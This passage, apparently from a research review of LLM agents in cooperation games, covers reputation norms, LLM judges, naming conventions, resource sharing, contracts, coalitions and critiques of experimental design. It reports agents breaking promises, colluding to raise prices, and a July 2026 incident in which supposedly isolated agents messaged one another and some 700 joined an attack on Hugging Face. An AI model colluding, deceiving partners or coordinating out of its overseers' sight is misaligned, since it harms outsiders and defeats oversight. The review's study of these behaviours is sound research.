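Pires and colleagues also tried four extra instructions on four of the models:

- Universalisation: consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged this way.
- Empathising: consider what you would have done in the donor's place.
- Signalling: consider whether your verdict clearly rewards cooperation and discourages refusal.
- Motivation: consider that your verdict can affect whether others help, and that the goal is to maximise cooperation.

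The motivation instruction, which told the model to maximise cooperation, had a perverse effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its approval of helping a bad recipient rose from 62 to 87 per cent and its approval of refusing one fell from 70 to 44, so helping became the better choice for donors. By approving more readily of each cooperative act, the model moved towards image scoring. Image scoring helps when opinions are private, but it supports less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when they are shared.

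The instruction to empathise raised Phi-4's approval of donors that refused bad recipients from 53 to 84 per cent, enough to make refusal worthwhile. But it cut Llama 3.1 8B's approval of donors that helped *good* recipients from 85 to 43 per cent. The universalisation instruction reduced that figure to 2 per cent, so the model disapproved of almost every donor. An instruction that improves one model's judgements can make another's much worse, so developers would have to test it on each model. None of the four instructions simply stated a norm, so it remains unclear whether these models would apply simple standing if asked to.

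### One bad member in a group of four

A group may contain both good and bad members, and an agent that withholds its help from the group punishes everyone in it. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for norms that keep cooperation stable in such groups. They summarised the most successful ones as "all good, help; one bad, halt".

Suppose each member of a group of four can pay 1 point into a pot, which is then doubled and shared equally among all four. If A, B, C and D all have good reputations, they all pay and each gains 1 point. Suppose instead that D has a bad reputation and pays nothing. If the other three still paid, each would gain half a point and D would gain 1.5. Under the rule, A, B and C also pay nothing, so D gains nothing and they keep their good reputations. D can regain a good reputation by paying, which the rule requires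 because its three partners are all good. D then loses half a point and each of the others gains half a point.

The rule does not cover cases with two or more bad partners, because these are rare in a healthy population. If 5 per cent of agents are bad, a member of a group of four has exactly one bad partner 14 per cent of the time and more than one only 0.7 per cent of the time. But stopping for a single bad member sacrifices more cooperation in larger groups, which are more likely to contain one. At the same rate, 19 per cent of groups of four contain a bad agent, compared with 64 per cent of groups of 20. Wei and colleagues searched only groups of three and four.

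For groups of three, the search covered all 262,144 combinations of a norm and a strategy. When the pot doubled, 656 cooperative combinations were stable. When it grew by 10 per cent, 128 remained stable, and all of them followed the rule. In groups of four, 2,048 combinations followed the rule, and these achieved the highest cooperation. The search supports a weaker claim than the abstract's statement that the rule is necessary and sufficient for cooperation, since 528 combinations that did not follow it were also stable when the pot doubled. According to the paper's discussion, the rule is not sufficient, because a population that follows it can still collapse.

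### The tipping point

Cooperation can collapse when agents with bad reputations have too few chances to recover. Suppose groups have four members, and a bad agent can regain a good reputation only by contributing when its three partners are all good. Good agents always act correctly, but observers wrongly judge them bad 5 per cent of the time. A bad agent finds three good partners in 73 per cent of its groups if 90 per cent of the population is good, but in only 0.8 per cent if 20 per cent is good.

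When 30 per cent of agents have good reputations, wrongful condemnation lowers that share by 1.5 percentage points per round and recovery raises it by 1.8, so good reputations spread. At 20 per cent, the share falls by 1 point and recovers 0.6, so good reputations die out. The tipping point is about 27 per cent. Above it, the share climbs to 94 per cent, and below it, every agent ends up with a bad reputation.

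Only 12 of the 128 successful combinations for groups of three have a tipping point of this kind, and all 12 make recovery difficult. Wei and colleagues found that wrongful praise can remove the tipping point. In the case they examined most closely, none appeared as long as wrongful condemnation was at most 20 times as common as wrongful praise. In the example with groups of four, observers would only need to praise a bad agent by mistake about 0.6 per cent of the time to remove it, because the few agents praised this way would give the others someone to recover with.

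### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges

Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would follow the rule in groups of three. They varied the reputation of the agent being judged, the number of its partners in good standing (two, one or none), and whether it contributed. This gave 12 cases, and each model judged each case 50 times. The researchers labelled the actions X and Y in the prompt to avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect".

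With only this information, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, much like image scoring. Two longer prompts changed their verdicts somewhat. One described what the leading eight norms have in common in two-player games. The other stated the goal of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders, and said that withholding can be acceptable as a sanction. Both models became more willing to approve of withholding when both partners were bad, but approved of it in only a minority of cases when exactly one was bad. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are too forgiving to be reliable judges.

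The test is rather hard on the models, for several reasons. The neutral labels came with loaded descriptions, since X meant to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden" for a shared outcome. Repeating one prompt 50 times with the randomness setting at zero is also much less informative than using 50 different prompts. Most importantly, nobody told the models the rule. Wei and colleagues call it counterintuitive, because the obvious way to extend the leading eight to groups is to withhold cooperation when *all* partners are bad. The models' verdicts moved in that direction. The experiment shows that the models did not discover the better rule unaided, but it does not show whether they could apply it if told. Newer models, which may judge differently, have since replaced both.

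### When forgiveness is a fault

A judge can be forgiving in several ways, which have different effects. It may excuse agents that refuse to help good recipients, approve of helping defectors, or let a bad agent regain a good reputation by helping someone.

Excusing refusals directly benefits exploiters. Consider an agent that always refuses in a population of good donors. With GPT-4o as the judge, it keeps a good reputation after about 20 per cent of its refusals, so it earns about 1 point per turn as recipient when the benefit of help, b, is 5. A cooperator does better, earning 4 points from one turn in each role. With Llama 2 7B as the judge, the exploiter earns about 4.2 points and does better than the cooperator. If b were only 1.2, the exploiter would do better even with GPT-4o as the judge. In the simulations of Pires and colleagues, Llama 2 13B, which excused 16 per cent of refusals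 to good recipients, supported less cooperation than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral Large, which excused 3 per cent or fewer.

Approving of help for defectors does harm when the judge also condemns agents that refuse it, since those agents are trying to stop the free rider. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did both under the basic prompt, so they were too severe as well as too forgiving.

Forgiveness is useful when it lets bad agents recover a good reputation. This limits the damage from a false accusation and prevents the collapse that Wei and colleagues describe. Nearly all the models allow recovery because they approve of helping a good recipient. Recovery need not protect exploiters, since an agent can regain a good reputation only by helping.

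According to Wei and colleagues' formulas, in groups of three that follow their rule, wrongly condemning 1 per cent of agents lowers the group's payoff by about 2 per cent. Wrongly praising 1 per cent has almost no effect on the payoff, but the pot must grow by an extra 0.67 per cent to keep defectors out. That extra growth hardly matters if contributions double, but if they grow by only 2 per cent, wrongly praising 3 per cent of agents is enough to let defectors in. Occasional forgiveness therefore helps overall when cooperation is profitable and false accusations are common, but does net harm when the gains are small.

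Private opinions do not by themselves make leniency more valuable. Even under simple standing, the most lenient of the four norms that Pires and colleagues compared, cooperation collapses without shared reputations.

### One judge everywhere, or many

If every agent used the same model as a judge, they would share a norm, but Llama 3.3 70B's results show that a shared norm is not enough when agents have different information about the recipient. The agents would also share the model's biases, so an agent it judged unfairly could not get a different judgement elsewhere. On average, the models in the study by Pires and colleagues were more lenient when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman, and changing the names could shift approval by almost 10 per cent. The setting had a larger effect, with models almost 40 per cent less likely to excuse refusing a bad recipient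 when the scenario described a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits. Replacing the model could also change every agent's norm at once. Approval of refusing a bad recipient was 14 per cent with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 62 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Agents that use different models can disagree even when they have the same information. Suppose one observer uses Claude 3.5 Haiku and another uses Llama 3.3 70B, and both know that B is a defector. If their verdicts vary independently, they will disagree about A 74 per cent of the time when A refuses to help B and 71 per cent of the time when A helps. When the recipient is good, they will disagree less than 3 per cent of the time. Mixing models therefore causes little disagreement until defectors appear. Gossip would settle these disagreements only if listeners adopted one another's verdicts, as they do in the model of Kawakatsu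 and colleagues.

A mixed population can give donors better incentives than its most common model would alone. In a mix of Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusing a defector is the better choice as long as fewer than about 55 per cent of agents use Claude, because Llama's approval of the refusal outweighs Claude's disapproval.

Most theory barely covers such mixtures. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that standard models assume everybody uses the same norm, although experiments find that people differ. One exception, *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms*, let many norms compete and removed them one at a time. Cooperation could not emerge without image scoring and shunning, but both became minority norms once cooperation was established. A norm that works badly alone may therefore help cooperation start in a mixed population. *Indirect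 reciprocity in populations with group structure* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2022) considered groups that each have their own norm. It found that stern judging competes best, and that splitting information between groups lowers cooperation even when all groups use the same norm.

Applying different norms to different kinds of agent may help cooperation. In *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires (2025) modelled people who judge machines mainly by their actions and other people by their intentions. Machines that helped only those in good standing made it easier for people to tell cooperators from defectors, partly because machines took part in more encounters. In an earlier model with shared reputations, machines that helped everybody encouraged people to defect. An agent that forgives everyone may therefore harm cooperation when it chooses whom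 to help, as well as when it judges others.

Agents might also come to agree about one another by watching how others treat a recipient. Kobe University (2026) describes a model by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues in which observers think better of anyone who receives help and worse of anyone who is refused it. The team searched more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were both stable and highly cooperative, all of which involved judging recipients as well as donors. This requires no gossip, but if one donor refuses an innocent agent by mistake, every onlooker may think worse of the victim. Tham warns that judging recipients this way could lead to exclusion and bullying.

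## Conventions, agreements and coalitions without a leader

LLM agents can share a norm for judging one another without anyone imposing it. Groups of them can settle other matters without a leader too, but how hard this is depends on who would gain by going against the result. Under a convention, such as which name to use for something, each agent does best by doing what the others do. An agreement is harder to sustain because someone may gain by breaking it. Members of a coalition cooperate with one another while leaving others out or working against them, so the coalition's success may harm outsiders.

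### How a group settles on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies conventions with the naming game. Each group has 24 agents running the same model. At each step, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including what its partners chose. The agents don't know they belong to a group, because their prompt describes every encounter as another round with the same "Player 2".

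Two agents that choose at random match one time in ten, so each loses 35 points on average. Even so, groups running three of the four models agreed on a single letter by the 15th population round, a measure of time that adjusts for group size. Groups running Llama 2 70B, the oldest model, took longer. With Llama 3 70B, groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed. Llama 3 70B groups also reached agreement when they could choose from the whole alphabet, although the number of letters affected how long they took.

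Ashery and colleagues then reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each about half the time, but most groups ended up using M. Table values for Llama 3.1 70B show how this can happen. An agent that matches its partner almost always keeps its letter, and one that fails to match usually switches to its partner's. If both agents switch after a mismatch, the number using each letter stays the same. But agents that had matched with Q and then met a partner using M switched 94 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent in the reverse case. A meeting between two such agents therefore adds about 0.1 users of M on average, and this advantage accumulates.

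The table shows this bias and how many committed agents, meaning agents that always use the other letter, were needed to overturn an established convention.

| Model | First choices for M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
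| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Ashery and colleagues report a collective bias in all four models, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Its groups split 26 to 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time if they had no bias. The bias is clear in the three Llama models, so a developer that tests one agent at a time could miss a preference that appears only in groups.

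The minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q as their convention switched to M without any committed agents. Differences between models are hard to interpret, because the Llama 3 tests used larger groups, a memory of three encounters instead of five, and only three runs.

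These thresholds also show that the agents did not simply maximise their points. Matching earns the same reward with either letter, so an agent does best to keep the common letter as long as more than half of its partners use it. Most groups switched well before half of their members used the new letter, probably because agents with short memories gave too much weight to a few recent failures. A small minority could therefore change a convention without deceiving anyone.

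ALIGN's agents needed such a convention when they had to report conduct with unexplained digits. The naming game suggests that agents could develop one through experience, but agents in that game learn immediately whether they matched and earn points when they do. A recipient in ALIGN gets no such feedback or reward when later donors interpret the digit it reported.

### Sharing a lake

Agents in the naming game have no reason to break a convention once it is established. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a harder problem with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource they can exhaust. In the fishing version, a lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Every month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses for good if fewer than 5 tons are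 left. A full run lasts 12 months. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so each can catch 120 tons over the year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake and get nothing more.

Now suppose they agree on 10 tons each, but one takes 20. Only 40 tons remain, which grow to 80. To restore the lake, all five agents have to cut their catch to 6 tons each the next month. Over the two months, the cheat catches 26 tons instead of 20, while the other four catch 16 each instead of 20, a combined loss of 16 tons.

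GPT-4o did best of the 15 models Piatti and colleagues tested, preserving the resource for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus managed this in 47 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40, Qwen-110B in 20 and GPT-4 in 7. Most of the other models exhausted the resource within a month or two. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are only a starting point for judging current ones.

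Talking helped the agents limit over-use, the share of catches above the sustainable level. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four most successful models, over-use rose by 22 per cent. In the discussions, the agents mainly negotiated and shared information. They made excuses or imposed punishments in only 1 per cent of messages, so they had little defence against an agent that would not negotiate. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent and average catches fell by almost half. In one run, however, the original members persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

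A resource in GovSim can collapse without any agent breaking an agreement, because the models also struggled to work out how much they could safely take. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch on its own, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also preserved the resource for longer.

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory that said the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This increased survival by about four months on average. They call this universalisation, the idea behind one of the instructions that Pires and colleagues gave to judges. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit, which they had found hard to calculate, so better information may explain part of the improvement.

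### Promises and contracts

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested promise-keeping more directly. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, publicly announced what they would do in a game played only once, then chose their actions privately after seeing the other players' announcements. They departed from their own announcements 56.6 per cent of the time.

Some of these broken promises appear harmless. In one game, a player who volunteers gets nothing, and a player who doesn't gets $1 as long as somebody else volunteers. If nobody does, everyone loses $5. When two of three players have announced that they will volunteer, one of them can drop out and gain $1 without hurting anyone, so Shi and colleagues count this as a win-win deviation. Models took such opportunities 73 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for opportunities to gain at the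 group's expense. However, this classification assumes that everybody else keeps their promises. If both volunteers drop out for the same reason, all three players lose $5.

Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves, so the models were not breaking promises they had chosen to make. They expect models to break their own promises too, but *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) suggests that models may do so much less often. Its agents could promise to contribute to a common fund. Qwen broke 13.3 per cent of its 143 explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. The two studies' games differ too much to attribute the whole gap between their results to who wrote the promises. Honest models also did not always cooperate. Grok deceived others less than 1 per cent of the time, but it cooperated only 16 per cent of the time when agents could not communicate.

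In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated their own commitments. Two players cross a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player that doesn't reach it gets nothing. Each player can promise to use its own chips for some of the other's moves. Like a donation, each chip used this way takes 5 points from the giver but may be worth much more to the recipient.

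On average, players left 32 per cent of these promises unfulfilled, ranging from 1 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent with Qwen3-30B. Some of these failures may have occurred because players ran out of the right chips, not because they decided to cheat.

Wyse and colleagues then let players negotiate a contract before they moved. Another language model turned the agreed terms into a form that a program could enforce by making the payments automatically. The pair's average score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent without a contract.

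With a contract in ordinary language, both players reached the goal only 46 per cent of the time, which was worse than with no contract. The contract was the written record of their negotiation, and a language model decided at each turn whether it covered the next move. Players promised about as many payments in these contracts as in the other kinds, but they made fewer additional deals. When they declined a deal, they usually said the contract already covered what they needed, even when it didn't.

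The contracts also changed how the gains were shared. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's average score rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger player's score did not rise significantly. A stronger player acting only in its owner's interest would have had little reason to sign. Players could also negotiate side payments of up to 20 points, which should have let the weaker player compensate the stronger one, but many contracts with these payments were very one-sided.

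Although the players chose their own terms, a program or judge outside the pair enforced them. Reputation might replace this central enforcer if future partners could learn who had broken promises. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Wyse and colleagues tested this, because each game ended before a later partner could respond.

### Reaching agreement with faulty members

Groups can also fail to agree when nobody has anything to gain by refusing. *Can AI Agents Agree?* describes a game in which each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no preference about which number wins. In every round, all agents announce a number and explain their choice. The group succeeds if it stops within 50 rounds with all honest agents holding the same number, and that number is one an honest agent started with. The group can stop only if at least two-thirds of all agents vote to do so.

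Even without hostile members, only 42 per cent of the 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67 per cent with Qwen3-14B and 16 per cent with the smaller Qwen3-8B. It also fell from 47 per cent in groups of four to 33 per cent in groups of 16. Warning agents that hostile members might be present, although none were, reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75 to 59 per cent. Agents that prepare for attackers may therefore find it harder to agree with honest partners.

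These groups lacked a convention for reaching agreement. A group of honest agents could agree immediately if each adopted the lowest number announced in the first round. But a hostile member could exploit that rule by announcing a number lower than any honest agent's.

Hostile members can also use the voting rule to cause delay. If four hostile agents join eight honest ones, stopping takes eight votes, so when the hostile agents always vote to continue, one hesitant honest agent can keep the group from finishing. The experiments tested only two fairly small models from the same family, so larger models may do better.

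Other researchers try to limit the influence of faulty agents by changing how a group combines opinions. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), several agents score each proposed answer, and the scores are combined using a version of the median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 7, 8 and 8 points and two hostile ones give it zero, the average is 4.6, but the median is 7. This protection depends on most evaluators being honest, so one party with enough false identities could defeat it.

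Agents also need a measure of a message's trustworthiness that its sender can't control. Some methods rely on each agent's stated confidence, which a hostile agent can exaggerate. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), receivers assess that confidence themselves, so, as with gossip, they need some independent basis for doing so.

### Choosing allies

Agents that choose their own groups may do better by leaving others out. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) models agents that sort themselves into teams. A team is as good at each skill as its best member, and its members share equally what remains after subtracting a coordination cost that grows faster than the team's size. In one example, two agents earn about 0.10 each as a pair but only 0.02 each if a third agent joins them, because the useful skill it adds doesn't make up for the extra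 coordination cost.

Guo and colleagues call a set of teams stable if no agent would prefer to join another team or work alone. They ran 2,400 trials with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The teams were stable in 42 per cent of cases with an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 73 per cent when it guided agents through a comparison of possible teams.

These figures do not show that agents found the most profitable teams. Under the published formula, the strongest member of any team would earn more alone. A team's combined ability can't exceed the sum of its members' abilities, so an equal share can't exceed their average. Each member also bears a larger coordination cost than it would alone. In the example, all three agents would earn between 0.30 and 0.34 by working alone, so none should join a team.

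Guo and colleagues assess stability by the preferences that agents declare, and point out that an agent can add to stability by consistently preferring a worse team. Their results therefore seem to show how settled those preferences were, but they do not show whether the teams would have lasted once members saw what they earned.

Alliances come under more pressure when only one agent can win. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) presents a conquest game in which players negotiate privately while racing to complete secret objectives. Their deals are not binding, so alliances can form and break as interests change. LLM agents were more reliable partners than people, and they accepted 67.6 per cent of deals without a counteroffer, against 56.3 per cent for people. Negotiating this way may not have served them well, since prompts that changed how the agents negotiated raised their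 win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent.

Voting rules also affect who gets left out. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), three agents represent different groups and vote on a plan that one of them proposes, either by majority or unanimously. Suppose each group gets 2 points if no plan passes. One plan would give them 5, 3 and 0 points, and another would give each of them 3. Under majority rule, the first group's representative can propose the unequal plan and win the second representative's vote, which leaves the third group worse off. A unanimity rule lets the third representative veto that plan, but if the first representative proposes it anyway, the veto leaves each group with 2 points instead of the 3 it would have received under the equal plan.

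In the game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents win by agreeing on members to vote out until few enough remain. They can choose anyone, so the problem resembles the naming game, except that they must agree on a member instead of a letter. A small bias shared by the agents could therefore determine who is voted out, even if that agent has done nothing wrong. In RepuNet, by contrast, clusters formed as agents cut their links with defectors.

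*Agent Island* (2026) describes a game in which seven agents negotiate privately and vote out one member in each of five rounds. The five excluded agents then choose the winner from the remaining two. An agent that betrays its allies may later need their votes, so it has a reason to protect its reputation even with agents it helps to exclude.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

The colluding pair in ALIGN harmed other agents in the same game, but cooperation can also harm people outside the game. For example, sellers cooperate to keep prices high when each gives up the extra sales it could win by undercutting the others, and their customers pay more as a result.

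*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two LLM agents that valued future profits raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase was 36 per cent with three such agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. It was 10 per cent when a patient agent faced a short-sighted one. Larger and more varied groups may find it harder to collude, although pairing a larger model with a smaller one reduced the increase only slightly, to 21 per cent.

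Agents can arrive at high prices without instructions to collude. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers could exchange messages. One tried a higher price, the others followed, and prices rose step by step. In another simulation, the sellers agreed from the start to fix prices.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone do not prove that a cartel exists. Agents may have misread the market. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to see how agents respond when one of them lowers its price. In an enforced cartel, the others cut their own prices enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Reputation could strengthen such a cartel, because sellers could use gossip to identify and punish whoever lowered prices.

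Coordination can also cause more direct harm. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

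## How the experiments test an intervention

The donor game, RepuNet and ALIGN each give a group of LLM agents a way to learn about one another's past, then measure how often the agents cooperate. To show that reputation caused the cooperation, researchers need a second group that lacks reputation and is otherwise the same. None of the three experiments has quite that comparison.

### The designs side by side

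| | Donor game | RepuNet | ALIGN (donation game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who observes an act | The two partners, and later donors through the record | The two partners | The two partners |
| Who reports it | Software | Either partner, to one listener | The recipient, to everyone |
| Length | 12 rounds, total not disclosed, over ten generations | Until cooperation levelled off | 36 encounters, described as either 36 or endless |
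| Agents | 12 | 20 | 9 |
| Same model throughout a group | Yes | Yes, with different character descriptions | Yes |
| Hostile agents | None | None, though half are self-interested | None in the main test, one or two in separate tests |
| What the comparison group lacks | The older gifts in the record | Written opinions and gossip | Messages, and the warning that someone will write them |

When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record, donors still saw the recipient's latest gift, so the comparison measures the value of a longer record, not of reputation as a whole. RepuNet's control group lacks both the information about reputation and the regular reminders of it.

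A controlled comparison should keep the model, the payoffs, the number of encounters and the rest of the prompt the same. Ideally, it also uses the same random pairings in both conditions, so that neither benefits from a lucky order of partners. Prompt length matters too, because a gossip log makes prompts longer, and longer histories sharply reduced one model's cooperation in *The Memory Curse*.

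ALIGN's comparison of horizons comes close to isolating a single change. Both versions stop after 36 encounters, and they differ mainly in what agents read about the game's length. ALIGN's comparison of groups with and without gossip changes more than one thing.

### The warning and the messages

Donors in ALIGN's gossip condition can read what others have written. They also read that the recipient will publish a message about them, "permanently logged and visible to all future agents", and that future agents may act on past messages. Donors in the control group read that others will not observe their action and nobody will broadcast a message. If donors help more in the gossip condition, they may be responding to the messages, the warning that the recipient will write about them, or both.

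The warning is a legitimate part of the design, because players need to know the rules and sellers in a real marketplace know that buyers can post reviews. The log and the warning together are the right thing to test for someone deciding whether to add a public log. But Zhu and colleagues also claim that agents use gossip to judge who is trustworthy. Their main comparison cannot establish this, because agents that cooperated only to avoid exposure would produce the same result.

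Two further conditions would separate the explanations:

| Condition | Donors read the warning | Donors read messages | Messages name the right agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN's control | No | No | – |
| Warning with an empty log | Yes | No | – |
| Log with shuffled names | Yes | Yes | No |
| ALIGN with gossip | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row adds one element to the row above. If cooperation rises with the empty log, the warning caused the increase. A further rise with shuffled names would mean agents respond to what they read about the group in general, such as frequent praise for helping. Only a difference between the last two rows would show that individual records matter.

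In the new conditions, agents that have written messages will see an empty log, which the prompt could explain by saying that messages appear only after eight encounters. At γ = 0.99, this delay reduces the present value of the later payoffs by only about 8 per cent, so the warning should keep most of its effect.

Shuffling names has no effect if every agent helps, because every message then reports the same behaviour. The test therefore needs some agents that always refuse, perhaps three of the nine. Donors can use correct names to help the cooperators and refuse the defectors, but if the names are shuffled they cannot distinguish the two groups and should help both equally often. The software should leave messages about the reader's own encounters unchanged, because a donor that finds a false account of its own conduct may stop trusting the log.

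### Help before anyone has gossiped

In ALIGN, donors running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner helped in every decision when agents could gossip and in none when they couldn't. The first donor in each run followed this pattern too, although it had no messages to read in either condition, so it must have helped because it anticipated what later agents would read.

Indirect reciprocity requires agents to anticipate reputation, by helping in order to earn a good record, and to respond to it, by treating recipients according to their records.

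Some later decisions also cannot be responses to a recipient's record, because about half the agents take their first turn as recipients, before anyone could have reported on them as donors. Roughly four or five of the 36 decisions in a run therefore involve a recipient without a record. In a run where every agent helps, no donor meets a recipient with a deserved bad record, so 100 per cent cooperation does not show that the agents would refuse to help a defector. The separate test with a silent defector provides better evidence for that.

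Zhu and colleagues could learn more from their existing runs by sorting donors' decisions into four groups: those made with an empty log, and those about recipients with no record, a good record, or a bad record. The difference between the last two groups would measure how strongly donors respond to reputation.

### Removing reflection and hints

In ALIGN's standard version, agents keep their reflections in memory, and their prompts include hints that mention subgame-perfect equilibrium and recommend testing single departures from a strategy. Zhu and colleagues removed the reflections and the hints in separate tests. The table shows cooperation in the open-ended games with gossip.

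| Model | Donation game, standard | Without reflection | Without hints | Two-sided game, standard | Two-sided game, without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 99% | 98% | 68% | 85% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 98% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 98% | 91% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 100% | 58% | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
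| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 100% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 0% | 46% | 70% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 69% | 49% | 30% |

Without reflection, average cooperation in the donation game fell only from 86 to 74 per cent, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that reflection helps weaker models but is not the main cause of cooperation. However, the effect differed greatly between models. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating altogether without reflection, while Gemini's cooperation rose from 60 to 98 per cent. Gemini's results with reflection varied so much between runs that the rise could be chance, but it does not support the idea that reflection helps weaker models in general.

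They also conclude that the hints make no significant difference. This fits the donation game, where the average fell by only 3 points, but not Kimi-K2's results in the two-sided game. That model never cooperated without gossip. With gossip, it cooperated 70 per cent of the time with the hints and 14 per cent without them, so most of the apparent effect of gossip depended on the hints. Even without the hints, the prompt still includes a question about whether deviating would increase the agent's expected payoff. Removing all game theory from the prompt might change the results further.

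The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4o Mini and o4-mini cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time in all three versions of the donation game. The benefit of gossip therefore looks robust for these models, though GPT-4o Mini already helped fairly often without it. For Kimi-K2 and Qwen3, the benefit depends on how the prompt is built.

Even the layout of a prompt can change how much agents cooperate. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma the same description of a strategic, payoff-maximising player, formatted as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only the format shifted cooperation by up to 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by 1 point with another model. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a prompt that is robust with one model will be robust with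 another.

Ren and colleagues argue that RepuNet is robust to wording because it worked in three scenarios with similar prompts and different task descriptions. This shows that RepuNet works for several tasks, but it does not test wording as Ye and colleagues did. They kept the task and meaning fixed and changed only the presentation. A similar test of RepuNet or ALIGN would rewrite the prompts for both conditions in several equivalent ways and check whether the difference between the conditions remains.

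### What five runs can show

ALIGN's five runs per condition contain 180 decisions, which are not independent because each donor reads what earlier recipients wrote. One early refusal can affect the rest of the run. Ye and colleagues therefore treat each run as a single observation, and they use 30 runs per condition.

Five runs can miss fairly common outcomes. If one group in five collapsed into universal refusal, five runs would include no collapse about a third of the time. Five successes out of five are also weak evidence that a system nearly always works, because a system that succeeded only 55 per cent of the time would produce them about one time in 20. Thirty successes out of thirty are stronger evidence, because a system would need to succeed about 90 per cent of the time to produce them that often.

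Zhu and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. The model then gives its most likely answer, which makes results easier to reproduce but reduces the variation that repeated runs are meant to reveal. The first donor reads almost the same prompt in every run, with different names, so the first decisions in five runs may effectively be one decision repeated. A deployed agent may run at a higher temperature, where an occasional unlikely refusal could change the record that every later donor reads.

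At least one of the published margins of error cannot be right for five runs. For Qwen3 in the standard donation game, Zhu and colleagues report average cooperation of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.24. The standard error estimates how far an average from five runs is likely to be from the average of very many runs. Five values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.69 are most spread out when three are 1, one is 0.45 and one is 0. Their standard error is then

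√(0.2055/5) ≈ 0.20,

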